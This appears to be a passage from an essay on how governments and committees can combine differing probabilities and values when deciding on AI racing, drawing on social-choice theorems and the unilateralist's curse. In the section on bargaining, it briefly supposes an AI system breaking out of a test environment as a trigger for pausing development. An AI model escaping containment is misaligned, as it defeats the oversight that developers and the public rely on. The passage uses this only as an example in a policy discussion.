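It is hard to say whether the chance is anywhere near 31%. Bessent himself was due to lead the American delegation to the September dialogue, and in his second essay Amodei praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But China called the proposal to pace AI a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Officials in Beijing have some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Easing the controls might make an agreement more likely, but it would also shorten the lead that the United States would need if the talks failed.

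## Deciding as a group whose members differ in both probabilities and values

Scott Bessent and Dario Amodei would probably fill in the decision table with different probabilities and values, and a committee that included both of them would have to combine their versions. If the committee takes the obvious approach of averaging its members' probabilities, averaging their values and calculating which action is best, it can select an action that every member rejects.

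Suppose racing cuts the probability of a rival victory by $r$ and raises the probability of an existential catastrophe by $d$. A catastrophe costs 100 and a rival victory costs $c$, so racing gains

$$rc-100d$$

| | $r$ | $d$ | $c$ | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 6 |
| Adviser B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 |
| Average of the inputs | 0.35 | 0.155 | 40 | −1.5 |

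Both advisers recommend racing, but holding back comes out ahead when we average their probabilities and their values. We can see where the −1.5 comes from by pairing each adviser's probabilities with each adviser's values.

| | With A's cost of 60 | With B's cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 6 | −18 |
| B's probabilities | 5 | 1 |

These four gains also average −1.5. Averaging probabilities and values separately therefore gives half the weight to two imaginary advisers, each with one real adviser's probabilities and the other's values. One of these imaginary advisers would put the gain from racing at −18, which outweighs the other three gains combined. The two real advisers' gains alone average 3.5.

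The committee may be wrong to ignore the −18. If A is the better forecaster and B's values are closer to the public's, −18 is the best estimate of racing's value to the public, even though no member holds both A's probabilities and B's values.

### If everyone shares the same probabilities

The conflict disappears when the members agree about the probabilities, because the group can then follow the *Pareto principle* by adding up its members' values. This principle requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and to be indifferent whenever they all are. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the group follows this principle, and the group and its members all maximize expected value, then the group's value for any outcome must be a weighted sum of the members' values.

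Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their favorite of these or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the favorite while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both gambles and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither cares which gamble the group picks, and the group must be indifferent too. If two coconuts are worth 0 to the group, then

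$$\tfrac12V(\text{both})=\tfrac12V(\text{only Ann})+\tfrac12V(\text{only Bob})$$

and pleasing both is worth the sum of pleasing each.

In the AI example, suppose A and B both adopt the average probabilities. Racing then gains 5.5 on A's values and loses 8.5 on B's. The average is −1.5, the same as the result using the average cost of 40. The advisers now disagree, so the group would no longer be overruling a unanimous recommendation by holding back.

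Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, and an official can choose them without noticing. The figure of 40 for a rival victory comes from setting a catastrophe at 100 for both advisers. If the official instead sets a rival victory at 100 for both, a catastrophe scores 167 for A and 500 for B, or 333 on average. A rival victory is then 30% as bad as a catastrophe instead of 40%. The official should therefore fix the scale before seeing anyone's answers.

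### If the probabilities differ too

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers groups that combine probabilities and values separately. It proves that if such a group keeps any probabilities its members all share, and never chooses an option when everybody prefers another, it must copy one member's probabilities. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a similar result that Mongin proved in 1995. If a group must be as rational as its members and follow the Pareto principle, then, under some technical conditions, one member dictates its probabilities or its values. With a stricter version of the principle, the group cannot meet both requirements.

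The two advisers' case shows how a group can be pushed towards a dictator. Suppose the committee adopts B's probabilities and keeps the average cost of 40. Racing now gains 3, so the committee still follows the advisers' unanimous recommendation. But suppose B thinks a pause would raise the chance of a rival victory by 10 percentage points and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 3. B calculates a gain of 1, and A also supports the pause because A thinks it would prevent much more danger. The committee would calculate a loss of 1 and reject a pause that both advisers support.

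Lowering the cost to 25 would lead the committee to approve this pause. But it would still reject a pause that cut the chance of a catastrophe by only 2.2 points, which B would narrowly support and A might too. Only B's own cost of 20 always avoids this problem, but the committee would then have both B's probabilities and B's values, and A would have no influence on its decisions.

Letting members give ranges of probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Earlier work had shown that a group that follows the Pareto principle then has to ignore somebody unless all the ranges overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that if members find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, they must also agree on which is most plausible. Suppose A thinks the risk is between 5% and 40%, most plausibly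 30%, and B thinks it is between 0.5% and 10%, most plausibly 1%. Their ranges overlap, but the group still has to ignore one of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a requirement that the group never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does. Under this requirement and the Pareto principle, the group has to ignore somebody even when all members share the same range, unless that range is a single probability.

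A committee can still decide despite these results, but it must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference or let one member decide.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Mongin thinks the committee should be willing to overrule some unanimous preferences. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, which they hate. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls their agreement *spurious unanimity*, because they agree on the bridge while disagreeing about what it will do and what would be good. An organization that offered to pay for the bridge would learn only that everyone wants it, and couldn't adopt everyone's reasons, because they contradict one another.

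*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than 83% sure that he will win, and they can't both be right. If they agreed on the probability that each would win, the duel's total expected value would be −4, whatever that probability was. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Washington and Beijing could both prefer an AI race to a treaty for the same reason, and their agreement would be a poor argument for the race.

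Gilboa and colleagues propose requiring the group to respect unanimity only when all members agree on the probability of every relevant outcome. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a linear combination of the members' probabilities, and its values a linear combination of their values. This permits the simple averages in the example of A and B, so the committee may hold back, but it doesn't have to, because the weights can be unequal. All but one of the members can even have zero weight, unless the group adds a rule against that.

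People who share the same probabilities can still agree on a decision for different reasons. In another version of Mongin's story, everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people more comfortable. Cynics support it because they want the destruction, and sentimentalists because they want the comfort. Gilboa and colleagues' condition still covers this agreement, even though each group only puts up with the effect the other wants.

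People can also share a probability that an outsider can tell is wrong, as in the earlier card game, where two players each gave a 50% chance to something that was certain. Mongin uses a similar case, with balls drawn from an urn, to argue against a proposal of his own that resembles Gilboa and colleagues'. The mistake disappears if the two people hear each other's first answers, so an official should let advisers compare answers before combining them.

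Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects to averaging the probabilities. He finds that a group that also wants to update consistently on new evidence must combine values linearly but probabilities geometrically. So the conflict between linear and logarithmic pools remains even when a committee includes values in the calculation.

### Investors and trustees

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that how much weight a unanimous preference should get depends on whose interests are at stake. Suppose two people consider an investment that pays off only if two independent events both happen, and that is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 10%. One person puts the chances of the two events at 90% and 10%, and the other puts them at 10% and 90%. Each therefore sees a 9% chance of success and opposes investing. But if the group averages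 their estimates for each event, it gets 50% for both and a 25% chance of success, so it invests.

If the two are investing their own money, Nehring thinks the group should respect their refusal, since neither believes the 25% and they are entitled to make their own mistakes. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences don't matter in themselves, and the group may follow its own reasoning. A government deciding about AI is more like the trustees, because a catastrophe would kill people who had no part in the decision. It therefore doesn't have to follow A and B's shared preference for racing.

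Whether the group's reasoning is sound depends on how each member's estimates are related. The 25% is right if each person is equally likely to be right about each event, and being right about one doesn't make them more or less likely to be right about the other. If one of them is right about both events, the chance is 9%. A's high estimates and B's low ones may also be related, because they may reflect different theories. A may expect AI to give its owner enormous power, while B expects an ordinary technology. A's theory would then explain both why A estimates a large effect on the rival's chances and why A thinks a rival victory would be so bad, and it would make little sense to combine A's probabilities with B's values.

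### Ways for a group to decide

A government can *divide the work* by pooling probabilities from forecasters and taking values from people with the authority to set them. With A and B's average probabilities, racing is worthwhile if the loss from a rival victory is more than 15.5/0.35, or about 44. The people who set the values then only have to decide whether a rival victory is more than about 44% as bad as a catastrophe.

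But the values can include probabilities. A's loss of 60 might partly reflect a forecast of permanent authoritarian rule, so the official should split the 60 into a probability and a value, as in the earlier calculation for a Chinese victory.

The division also gives advisers a reason to shade their forecasts. If A lowered $d$ from 0.30 to 0.26 and nothing else changed, the averages would favor racing. Sending each question to a different specialist can be worse. Suppose A, the expert on AI, supplies $d$, and B, the expert on China, supplies $r$. Even if everyone accepts A's cost of 60, racing has an expected loss of 24, although A would expect a gain of 6 and B a gain of 5.

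The committee can instead *vote on the actions*. A and B would both vote to race, so a vote between two actions never overrules a unanimous committee. With three actions, majorities can go in a circle:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Race | Seek an agreement | Hold back |
| Second | Seek an agreement | Hold back | Race |
| Third | Hold back | Race | Seek an agreement |

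Racing beats an agreement by two votes to one, an agreement beats holding back, and holding back beats racing, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

A vote also doesn't record people's reasons. If everyone later learned that the loss from a rival victory would be only 20, A should switch sides and B shouldn't, but a record of two votes for racing wouldn't show this. Voting on the reasons instead brings back the original problem. In Nehring's example, three judges must award damages if a defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge accepts a different two of these conditions, so each would refuse damages. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so the panel awards damages if it votes on the conditions separately.

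Members can also *bargain*, using their disagreements to reach a deal. For example, a minister who wants to race and one who wants to hold back could agree to race until an AI system next breaks out of a test environment, and then to stop. The first accepts because they give such a breakout a 5% chance, and the second because they give it 60%. Like the duel, their agreement rests on conflicting beliefs, but it makes the policy depend on evidence about which of them is right. However, bargaining favors people who lose little if talks fail, whether or not they are right. One ministry could also accept faster AI development in exchange for a larger budget, while the public bears the risk.

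Dividing the work suits a government best because it leaves a record of which judgments were forecasts and which were values. The official should also show which decision each adviser's own probabilities and values favor. If the combined calculation favors a decision that none of the advisers' numbers support, as it does with A and B, the official should identify the combination of probabilities and values that produced the result and ask whether anyone could defend that combination.

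Skill at forecasting doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how bad a rival's victory would be, and executives of AI companies have a financial stake in the answer. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide, because voters can remove its members. Gilboa and colleagues argue that a president who won narrowly should still give weight to the losing side's values, and they worry that the impossibility results could become an excuse for not doing so. China's leaders have a weaker claim to speak for their public because they never face a contested election. Neither government has a mandate from the rest of the world, which would suffer equally from human extinction, so both have reason to publish the values they use and let other countries challenge them.

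### When one developer can go ahead alone

All of these procedures assume that the group can stop a member who disagrees. If any one of several developers can build a dangerous system alone, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm and brought them in 1859. The curse resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

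Suppose five developers care only about the common good and agree that a new system is worth building if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. The true risk is 25%, and their estimates are 18%, 22%, 25%, 27% and 33%. The average estimate equals the true risk and four of the five refuse to build, but the developer who estimated 18% builds the system.

Bostrom and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. If each of $N$ developers has an independent chance $p$ of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile, the chance that at least one builds it is

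$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the estimates are normally distributed around the true risk with a standard deviation of 5 points, $p$ is 16%. The chance that somebody builds the system is then 58% with five developers and 97% with twenty. The next table compares ways for the five developers to decide. It also includes a system with a true risk of 15%, which they *should* build.

| Who decides | Chance of building at a 25% risk | Chance of building at a 15% risk |
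|---|---|---|
| One developer, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Any developer can go ahead | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any can, but only if its own estimate is below 15% | 11% | 97% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse. When everyone has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and a good project usually fails. A treaty that every country must ratify has the same weakness.

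A stricter personal limit, as in the third row, works without communication. In a model with similar assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find that when four actors could go ahead with a project, each should act only if it looks better than break-even by about one standard deviation. But all five developers have to adopt the stricter limit. If one keeps using the 20% limit, the chance of building the dangerous system rises from 11% to 23%.

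Majority voting does best in the table, but it requires the developers to find one another, hold a vote and follow the result. A vote among developers may be biased, because people who thought AI too dangerous to build never started a company. Bostrom and colleagues discuss giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, and excluding any member who intends to ignore the result, but either change could be hard to agree on.

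Developers can also share their evidence before deciding. They may still disagree afterward, as the persuasion tournament showed, and sharing evidence could spread dangerous knowledge. Laws can settle the matter within one country, but the most permissive country then decides for the world. A voluntary moratorium has worked at least once. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they kept to it until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines.

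If the developers share their mistakes, the table overstates both the problem and how much voting helps. Five developers who all trust the same flawed safety test will give the same estimate, so the chance of building the dangerous system is 16% under every rule with a 20% limit. But real developers profit from going ahead, so the danger may be greater than in a model where everyone is altruistic.

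*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people who act without permission do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would probably have opposed it. They accept that such acts may have helped humanity overall, perhaps by offsetting too much deference to authority, but suggest that people may also remember successes more easily than failures. A rule against acting alone would have discouraged a reckless launch, but also Jacob Coxon's public warning. The rule makes more sense for building and releasing dangerous systems, where one mistake could be irreversible, than for warnings, which other people can check and reject.
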